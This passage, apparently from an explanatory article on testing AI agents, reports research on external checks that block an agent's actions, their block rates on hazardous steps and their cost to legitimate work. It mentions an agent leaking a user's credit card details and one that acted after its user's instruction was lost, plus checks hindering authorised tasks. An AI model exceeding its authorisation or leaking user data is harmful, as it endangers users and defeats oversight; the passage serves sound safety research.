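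Developers need tests as well as written rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of tests that measure how well models follow OpenAI's Model Spec. But a test can encourage the wrong behaviour if it rewards only finished tasks. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites a finding by Kapoor and colleagues that graders for web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

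Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a check that blocks an agent's next action if required information is missing, if the agent can't confirm the current state, or if nobody has authorised a high-impact step. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, such checks blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions. They also hindered some legitimate work, with usability on authorised tasks between 75% and 92%. Because such a check runs outside the model's conversation, it could still have stopped Yue's agent after compaction removed her instruction.
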